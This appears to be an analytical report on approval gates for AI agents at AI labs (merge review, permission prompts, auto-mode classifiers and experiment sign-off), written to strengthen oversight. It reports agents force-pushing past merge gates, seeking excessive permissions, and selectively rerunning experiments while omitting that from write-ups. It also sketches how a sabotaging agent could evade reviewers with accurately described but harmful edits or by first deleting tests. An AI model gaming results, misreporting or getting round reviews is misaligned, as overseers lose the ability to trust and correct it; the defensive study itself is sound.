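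If the agent could approve its own requests, a saboteur's request would always pass, and the log would look just as tidy. Having another copy of the same model approve requests would help little if the copies shared a goal as well as blind spots. If the agent could edit the log, the auditor could not rule out that even an honest agent had altered the entries, and so could not use the log to incriminate or clear it.

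### When both approvers read the same summary

The argument for requiring two approvals assumes that one deception cannot obtain both. If both approvers read only the agent's summary, a single misleading sentence describing the change as a memory fix can deceive them both.

Suppose an approver who reads the change itself recognises 60% of harmful ones. Two such approvers, working independently, would catch 84%. Now suppose the agent's summaries hide the harm completely in half of cases, and an approver who reads only the summary recognises 60% of the rest. One such approver would catch 30% of harmful changes and two would catch 42%, which is still fewer than the 60% caught by a single approver who reads the change.

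Even in this case, the second approval protects against a stolen account or a corrupt employee, and the second approver may notice a problem in the summary that a tired colleague missed. But giving the approvers different evidence helps more, as with the access requests. If one reads the summary and the other reads the change, the detection rate under the invented figures is 72%.

SLSA requires the system to show reviewers clearly what will result from accepting a change. For a setting such as this one, a reviewer can easily read the changed line but can learn little from it about the effect. The second approver could run the program on the same stored answers with the old limit and the new one, and would see the count of dangerous answers fall from 50 to 36.

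## What does review before merging code catch?

Merge approval has a longer record than the other gates because programmers were reviewing each other's code long before AI agents wrote any. Most of that record concerns honest mistakes by people. Agents opened almost no pull requests before 2025, so research on how people review agents' code is new.

### Anthropic's merge gate

In February 2026, Anthropic's merge gate required human review. Claude also reviewed changes but could not block them, and automatic tests checked security invariants, which are rules that must always hold. For example, if two machines should never be able to send each other network traffic, a test confirms that they can't. A change that breaks the rule fails the test whether its author made a mistake or meant harm.

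These tests are the closest a merge gate comes to Clark and Wilson's verification procedures, because each has a definite right answer. But they check only the rules that somebody thought to write down, and nobody could write a simple test for whether an experiment fairly measures how dangerous a model is.

Review covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Much of the code that an AI would target in diffuse sabotage of safety research may therefore never be reviewed.

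On very rare occasions, Claude Opus 4.6 took actions that could bypass a merge gate. Anthropic mentions attempts to force-push changes to a repository's main branch, which overwrites the shared code directly instead of proposing a change to it. An organisation can configure a repository to refuse force-pushes from everyone.

In an April 2026 update covering a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the same three checks and the same gap, with Opus 4.6 replacing Opus 4.5 as the reviewing model. The company acknowledged that its blocking measures, which include merge review, were not directly aimed at the sabotage pathways, though it thought they made some of them harder. The larger change came later, when automated review expanded and, if thezvi's reading of the August report is right, people stopped doing most of the reviewing.

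Neither the February nor the April description of the merge gate gives a miss rate for the human reviewers or for Claude, so estimates of what review catches have to come from studies of other teams.

### What reviewers notice

Security specialists disagree about how much manual review achieves. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, considers secure code review probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early. The paper also cites Edmundson and colleagues, who warned that manual review could be expensive and impractical because several people may have to inspect a piece of code before one finds a vulnerability.

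Both could be right. If reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one of four will notice it 76% of the time, but most merge gates require only one or two reviewers.

Developers often miss even common vulnerabilities that are easy to detect. They may not know what a vulnerability looks like, or they may be thinking about something else. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) tested the second explanation in an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change and its vulnerabilities, brought no significant further improvement.

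If "eight times" refers to probability, at most one in eight reviewers found the vulnerability without the instruction. If it refers to odds, which statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes often report, the share who found it could have risen from 30% to 77%, for example. Either way, many reviewers who would have missed the flaw without the instruction were able to recognise it.

An organisation can tell its reviewers to look for sabotage with almost no effort, and this experiment is a good reason to do so. But the participants were looking for a familiar type of flaw. A reviewer hunting for security vulnerabilities could easily approve a line that discards long answers from a safety experiment, because that line is not a vulnerability. Asking reviewers to check whether a change could alter the experiment's result, and in which direction, would probably help more. The warning may also become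 less effective over time, because reviewers who hear it about every change and never find any sabotage are likely to stop heeding it.

### Redundant code and friendly reviewers

Agents' code can have faults that reviewers do not seem to mind. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents write new functions (named pieces of code that do one job) when a project already has one that does the same thing. They compared pull requests by agents and people in popular Python projects on GitHub, where many programmers share their code.

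Ordinary tools find duplicates by matching text, so they miss a function that does the same thing with different code. Huang and colleagues instead used a language model trained on code to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does. After using another tool to exclude functions that the author had only moved or renamed, they compared every new function with every function already in the project. They scored each pull request by its closest match, so one blatant duplicate was enough for a high score.

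This comparison needs a lot of computing power, so it covered only 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of almost 1.9. More conventional measures hardly distinguished the two groups. Agents added about 24 lines and people about 23, and very few changes by either group were complex enough to count as high-risk.

We can't tell from the averages how many pull requests contained a true duplicate, and crewAI may not be typical. Still, the result is plausible, and duplication is a useful example of a fault that a reviewer can't see by reading only the changed lines. A duplicate function may work and pass every test. The harm comes later, when someone fixes a bug in the original but not in the copy, because they don't know the copy exists.

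Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on people's review comments from the full set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents' code looks so plausible that reviewers become less vigilant.

Their data are too indirect to establish this. They measured redundancy in one project and emotion across many, and did not test whether reviewers were friendlier about the redundant changes. Perhaps people just see less point in getting angry at a program. The classifier was trained on general English, so it may also misread technical discussion. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* overstates the evidence when it cites the study as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents'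 code. The study measured the tone of comments, and a reviewer can reject a change politely.

### How much agent code merges without human review

Human review can catch problems only in the changes people review, and estimates of the share of agents' pull requests that receive no human review run from about a tenth to more than four-fifths. The highest estimate comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) and the lowest from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), although both used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) and Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted only merged pull requests.

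| Source | Agents' pull requests studied | What counts as no human review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 in projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) | No visible human participation | 84% |
| Amplifying | 230 merged in May and June 2026 | No human reviewer other than the author | 44% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Those merged in February 2026, from a sample of 2,860 projects | No human review at all, even by the person who ran the agent | About 12% |
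| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 closed, in projects with at least 500 stars | No human comment | 11% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read every line before approving it. Their 84% consists of 61% with no recorded review and 23% reviewed only by other AI agents.

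Whether people visibly take part in a pull request also seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. In projects with pull requests by both, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's work. Someone steering an agent towards a finished product may pay little attention to whether the product is safe.

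Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the stable rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since a project can start requiring reviews while its reviewers become less careful.

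It is less reassuring that agents' pull requests often had no independent human reviewer. Averaged across projects and over the whole period, the person who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. By comparison, the author was the only person in the discussion in 21.5% of people's pull requests. Someone else took part in about a quarter of agents' pull requests and nearly half of people's.

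Whether the employee who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer depends on the threat. If the agent is the saboteur, the employee is a second party who doesn't share its goal. But the employee wants the task finished and may have spent an hour reading the agent's account of the problem. A colleague new to the change is more likely to question that account.

In projects that merged some work without review, how often agents' changes went unreviewed also depended on the type of change. The rate was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for refactors (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's changes, it was between 8% and 14% for every type. Agarwal and colleagues think projects decide which changes to review by how risky they look.

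Reviewing code but not changes to tests is a sensible way to catch honest mistakes but a poor defence against sabotage, because the tests help determine what can be merged. GitHub warns that agents whose code fails the automatic tests sometimes remove or skip a test. It advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests unless the author can justify it. If nobody reads changes to tests, an agent could first remove the test that would catch its sabotage, then submit a harmful change that passes all the remaining tests.

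In Amplifying's data, a person other than the author reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's merged pull requests but only 33.3% of Claude Code's. These percentages are rough because the 230 pull requests are spread across six agents. Part of the gap may come from whose account opens the pull request. The employee who ran the agent can count as a reviewer if the agent uses its own account, but counts as the author if it uses the employee's.

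All four sources cover public projects, many of which don't formally require review. A company that requires approval for every merge can bring the share of unreviewed changes close to zero, but the requirement can't make the reviews thorough. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi et al., 2026) found that people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests by agents than of those by people, and that the median pull request in both groups had no comments on specific lines of code. When people intervened in agents' work, they mostly gave guidance, for example by explaining the project's conventions.

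There is some evidence on the other side. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code by people. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or just that the agents needed more attempts to get the code right.

### What a reviewer can learn from one change

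A reviewer of a single change can judge what the changed lines do and whether they match the description. Reviewers apparently notice some mismatches. Gong and colleagues, cited by Duma and colleagues, found that agents' pull requests with inaccurate descriptions were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge.

A competent saboteur would therefore describe its change accurately and give an innocent reason for it. In the running example, the agent could write that its program now skips very long answers to prevent crashes. The description would match the code, so a person or Claude checking for mismatches would find nothing wrong. To object, the reviewer would have to know that long answers are more likely to contain detailed dangerous material, or at least wonder whether they are.

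GitHub gives reviewers two pieces of advice that would help here. The first is to pick the most important piece of logic and trace it from input to output, checking the extreme cases. A reviewer who traced a very long answer through the program would find that it never reaches the count. The second is to require a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The sabotaged version would pass if this test only checked that the program doesn't crash on a long answer, but would fail if the test checked that the program counts a long answer with dangerous content, so someone other than the agent should decide what the test checks.

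Reading a change is much less useful for finding what the agent left undone. Suppose that while fixing the crash, the agent notices another bug that makes the program count some dangerous answers as safe. If the agent doesn't fix or mention it, the pull request contains nothing for a reviewer to object to. An honest agent could easily have overlooked the same bug.

Anthropic lists several forms that diffuse sandbagging might take. Two of them, buggy code and needlessly inefficient code, would be visible to a good reviewer if the code reached the merge gate. Fake data might be visible if the agent submitted it with the code. But an agent that takes too long over an experiment, proposes unpromising research or gives a false explanation for a bug may not change any shared code.

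A single review also can't reveal a pattern across many changes, and comparing changes is difficult even with all the records in one place. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging by looking for research areas where Claude did unusually badly, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

### Reviewing related changes together

One remedy is to review related changes a second time, as a group. Suppose an agent makes six changes in a month to the program that counts dangerous answers. For example, one skips very long answers, another treats a timeout as a refusal, and a third removes answers that look like duplicates. Each change has a reasonable explanation, but each hides about 3% of the dangerous answers the program would otherwise count.

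Suppose also that the team keeps a set of stored answers, 50 of them dangerous. Each change hides only one or two, which a reviewer might accept as a side effect of tidying up, but together the six changes hide about eight. A reviewer who runs the versions from the start and end of the month on the stored answers will see the count of dangerous answers fall from 50 to about 42, without reading any code. The reviewer can then undo the changes one at a time to find which ones lowered the count.

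An agent that decides how to split up and label its work can make related changes look unrelated, so it is safer to group changes for review by the files they touch and the results that depend on those files. Each group should include changes from separate sessions and from different copies of the same model, since the copies may share a goal.

Joint review should supplement the review of each change, because large changes are harder to review well. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a change's size and how widely it is spread affect both reviewers' workload and the defects they find. GitHub suggests that reviewers ask for a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files or if they can't describe its purpose in one sentence. A team that reviewed a month of changes all at once would probably catch less than if it reviewed each change separately.

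Some decision also has to wait for the second review. In its April update, Anthropic notes that people and AIs sometimes reread old code while working on something related or looking for bugs. This could expose sabotage, but possibly only after the company has acted on a false result. Comparing the two versions of the program becomes a gate if the release report can't use the count of dangerous answers until someone has made the comparison.

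To catch omissions, a reviewer needs to compare the finished work with a plan written before it began. If the team had listed the kinds of answers the program must handle, including very long ones and ones in other languages, a reviewer could check that each kind has working code and a test. GitHub recommends asking for an implementation plan before spending time on a large pull request. People should write or at least check the plan, because an agent could leave the same item out of both the plan and the code. Checklists had disappointing results in Braz and Aeberhard's experiment, which is a reason not to expect too much from this method, though a list of required items is easier to check than a list of flaws to look for.

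Neither comparison depends entirely on a merge. A team can run two versions of a research program on stored answers even if it never merged the code, as long as it kept both versions. But if the researcher ran the agent's copy and then deleted it, the reviewer has only the final number.

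## Do people read the permission prompts they approve?

A merge reviewer can judge only the code an agent submits. The commands the agent runs while it works take effect before any pull request exists, so coding tools have usually shown the user a permission prompt before running them. Each approval grants the agent a small permission, so the prompt is a gate, but it gives no protection if the user approves without reading it.

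### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

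Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a language model classifier approves or blocks commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

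Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out every combination.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A second approver adds very little if that approver doesn't read the prompts.

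Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published the result a week before making auto mode the default for many customers. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment or say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 937 blocks are largely the same decision repeated.

The testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the project. Engineers with a real database at stake would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and all of them encountered a dangerous command, which happens far less often to most engineers. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that it would remain even if these differences had a considerable effect, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of what engineers at an AI company would catch.

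The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to them. But it could partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who clicked through quickly would get there sooner and may have been careless from the start.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier tasks.

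In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

### What developers say about their own habits

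Developers describe themselves as only slightly more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that they are more likely to catch a harmful command if it looks dangerous than if it looks routine.

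Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful with its permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

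Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't review prompts more carefully either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. An AI company therefore can't assume that engineers who review code well or understand the risks will read the prompts.

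### The low-prevalence effect

Dangerous commands are also hard to catch because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures with noisy backgrounds. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

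Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The HealthManagement article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers during clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

People are even more likely to miss items that are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

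*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, when targets were rare, people could still tell them from harmless items about as well as when they were more common, but they changed how much evidence they wanted before reporting one. Smaller studies tended to find larger changes, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average change may be smaller than the published one.

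A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to refuse commands can miss many more dangerous ones, even if they are just as skilled at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion of commands follows a bell curve, with a higher average for dangerous commands than for safe ones. At one threshold for refusal, the reviewer catches 84% of dangerous commands but wrongly refuses 16% of safe ones, which would make the agent almost unusable. If the reviewer raises the threshold until they refuse only 3% of safe commands, they catch about 55% of dangerous ones. At 1%, they catch about 37%.

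In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. A developer who approves a command and sees the work continue gets similar feedback, because nearly every approval seems to have been correct. This feedback is especially misleading for diffuse sabotage, since the harm may not appear for months.

People's attention also wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were either common or rare, and found that people missed the rare ones mainly because their minds wandered. A developer who is thinking about the task while clicking "approve" is in much the same position.

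The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planting known targets among the ordinary trials helped, but mostly for targets of the kind planted. An organisation could likewise plant fake dangerous commands among real prompts, but its engineers might get better at spotting commands like the fakes without getting much better at spotting other dangerous ones.

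None of these experiments involved reading commands, so they can't show how much of the testers' 86% miss rate came from harmful requests being rare. They do suggest that staying alert is harder at a real gate, where only one request in many thousands may be harmful, than it was in Anthropic's experiment.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone is little evidence of whether they read them. If one prompt in 1,000 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

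Users treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands. If so, an organisation should replace many small approvals with a few large ones.

The figures don't establish that. A user may reject a plan because it is wrong, because they prefer another approach or because they thought of something to add. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People apparently watch for whether they will get what they asked for. A saboteur could propose a plan that does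 what they asked but places the harm in a detail they have no preference about.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) bears on whether people pay more attention to prompts when they see fewer of them. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. Another saw prompts for only the ten actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven unrequested ones.

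The people who saw all 18 actions approved 40% of the unrequested ones, and those who saw only ten approved 46%. Cutting the number of prompts almost in half, and making most of the remaining ones suspect, did not visibly increase scrutiny. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody, and some approvals were surely deliberate. For example, 88% of the group that saw everything let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

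These participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. The low-prevalence effect could explain the difference, since more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, but so could the prompts, which described each action in plain language. The 39% shows only that people read plans closely enough to have opinions about them. To test whether people scrutinize plans for harm, an experimenter would have to hide a harmful step in an otherwise attractive plan and count how many people object.

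### Rules that answer every later prompt

Claude Code users can also create an allow-rule, which lets the program run a certain kind of command from then on without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some rules are harmless, such as one that allows a code formatter. But 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it receives, including one the agent has just written, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively removed the approval gate if these figures are shares of all active users, or almost half had if they are shares of rule-writers.

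Creating the rule is then the decisive action. Every later command it covers runs without anyone reviewing it, so an investigator has no refusal to find and no reviewer to ask. A user who would hesitate over a request to delete a shared folder may accept a rule allowing Python commands in the middle of a task to save a few clicks, even though the rule permits that deletion and much more. An organisation should therefore examine a proposed rule more carefully than any single command and limit how long the rule lasts.

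Many users go further than writing rules. Anthropic found that 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

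Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so tools should not treat it as a lasting preference. If a tool shows a "stop asking" button after the tenth prompt, a tired user may make a permanent decision. But when Yan's participants set their rules before the day began, they picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Although this kept the approval step in place, they still approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about.

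### How auto mode decides

Auto mode keeps a check in place without asking the user each time. It can stop an action before it takes effect, unlike the supervisor that read agents' work after the fact in February. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic also uses it by default for its own work with Claude Code, and says teams that adopt it produce more.

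Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Reads and searches run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because people can review them later in the version history. Auto mode still applies narrow allow-rules but ignores broad ones for shells and interpreters. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

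The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of earlier actions because they may contain hostile instructions. This is a strict version of giving an approver the change without the author's summary. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overreached. With the user's messages also removed, the classifier missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

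The classifier has more than 20 rules for what to block, covering actions such as destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, skipping review, and interfering with other people's work. It also has to determine whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

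A fast filter gives each action a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had overreached, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

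With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the figures are accurate, a block multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 200. But if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, there would still be nearly 50 false alarms for every real catch. All 52 cases came from agents trying too hard to finish their tasks, so a block is much weaker evidence of sabotage than of danger.

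A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can look for another way to do the task. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent can be blocked several times before anyone investigates.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a different weakness. Auto mode allowed Claude Code to run a deployment tool because the user had asked for exactly that, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The paper's own approver first runs a command in an isolated copy of the system, then examines a short report of what changed. It blocked the deployment command based on that report. Its median decision took 3.2 seconds.

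The classifier does much worse on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 128 deliberately vague requests, such as to cancel some old jobs, where the right targets sat next to similar ones belonging to other people. The classifier let through 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Another 51 unsafe actions never reached it because they were edits to project files. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored data was missing, the agent achieved the same effect by editing the file that listed the data. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

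### Edits that never raise an alarm

Auto mode would be unlikely to catch the agent that makes its program skip long answers. The change is an edit inside the project, so it takes effect without a check. When the agent runs the program, the classifier can take the edit into account, but none of its rule groups covers a program that undercounts dangerous answers. A user reading prompts would do no better, because they would see a sensible fix for a crash. The 13.6% and 89% rates are both for obviously dangerous commands, and both would probably be close to zero for this edit.

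The classifier is better suited to the rare, conspicuous requests that a well-placed gate forces a saboteur to make. Its standard rules cover switching off logs, changing the agent's own permissions and pushing code directly to the main branch. An Anthropic employee once asked for read-only access to billing. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it.

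Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions that the classifier is meant to block even if the user asks for them, and organisations can extend the list. If turning off logging were on the list, the classifier would not have to decide whether the user had consented to it, which is the kind of decision behind most of its known misses. An engineer with a good reason to turn off a log would then have to do it personally or leave auto mode.

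## How can AI-run experiments be signed off?

Experiment sign-off can catch a misleading count of dangerous answers that got past both the merge gate and auto mode. An organisation can require approval before an agent uses computing time, before colleagues accept the result, and before the result changes a safety claim or a training recipe (the data, methods and settings that produce a model).

| Approval comes before | What the reviewer needs to see | Faults that remain invisible |
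|---|---|---|
| The agent spends computing time | The question, data, comparison methods, number of runs and rule for judging success | Bugs in code the agent has yet to write, and later departures from the plan |
| Colleagues accept the result | The approved plan, the code, and a record of every run, including failed ones | Flaws in data or measurements that everyone took for granted, and experiments nobody proposed |
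| The result changes a recipe or a safety claim | An independent rerun, a trial in realistic conditions, and any results that point the other way | Flaws that the rerun shares with the original, and harms that no test measures |

Each of these approvals takes work. Reading the agent's own report takes much less, but two recent experiments suggest that it is a poor substitute.

### Judging an experiment by its write-up

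*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain. After Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

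When Fable 5 and Sol got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective. Suppose the method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten will show a gain of about 1.5 points. A reviewer who sees only the best run can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

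The models also described their techniques at length without making clear that the techniques had little effect or drew on earlier work. A reviewer with only the write-ups would probably have concluded that both models had found something new that worked. Epoch AI's researchers avoided this mistake by checking the transcripts, which showed that both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye do not settle how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

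An honest write-up can also describe poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional chip time. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher, but their objections were specific.

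One agent had to design an alarm that would go off when changes in tabular data made a model's predictions less accurate. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, mostly on data with artificial changes. When these failed, it argued that no such signal could beat methods that ignore the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

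Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. The agents delegated parts of their work to subagents, which misreported results five times. The main agent, which had been told to double-check them, caught every case.

The original authors could therefore see what was wrong from the papers themselves, but a less expert reviewer might have missed it. One automated reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although other tools were much more negative. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A safety team that believed the paper about the alarm might have abandoned a promising line of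 research, which would also suit a sandbagging agent.

A larger study compared reviews with and without the underlying files. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). AI reviewers that could also read the code and logs scored them 0.85 lower. Some of the drop may be due to the different reviewers and instructions. But Zhang and colleagues also checked the papers by hand, and found that 31% of Claude Code's, 77% of Kimi Code's and 5% of Codex's contained numbers or settings that didn't match the files.

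Error rates vary between agents, so an organisation can't assume that another agent's rate applies to its own. All three agents also ran on models from early 2026 or before. Current models may do better, but Epoch AI's results from October are a reason not to assume so.

### Approving the plan first

Science has a well-tested version of plan approval. For a Registered Report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the result, whatever it is, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

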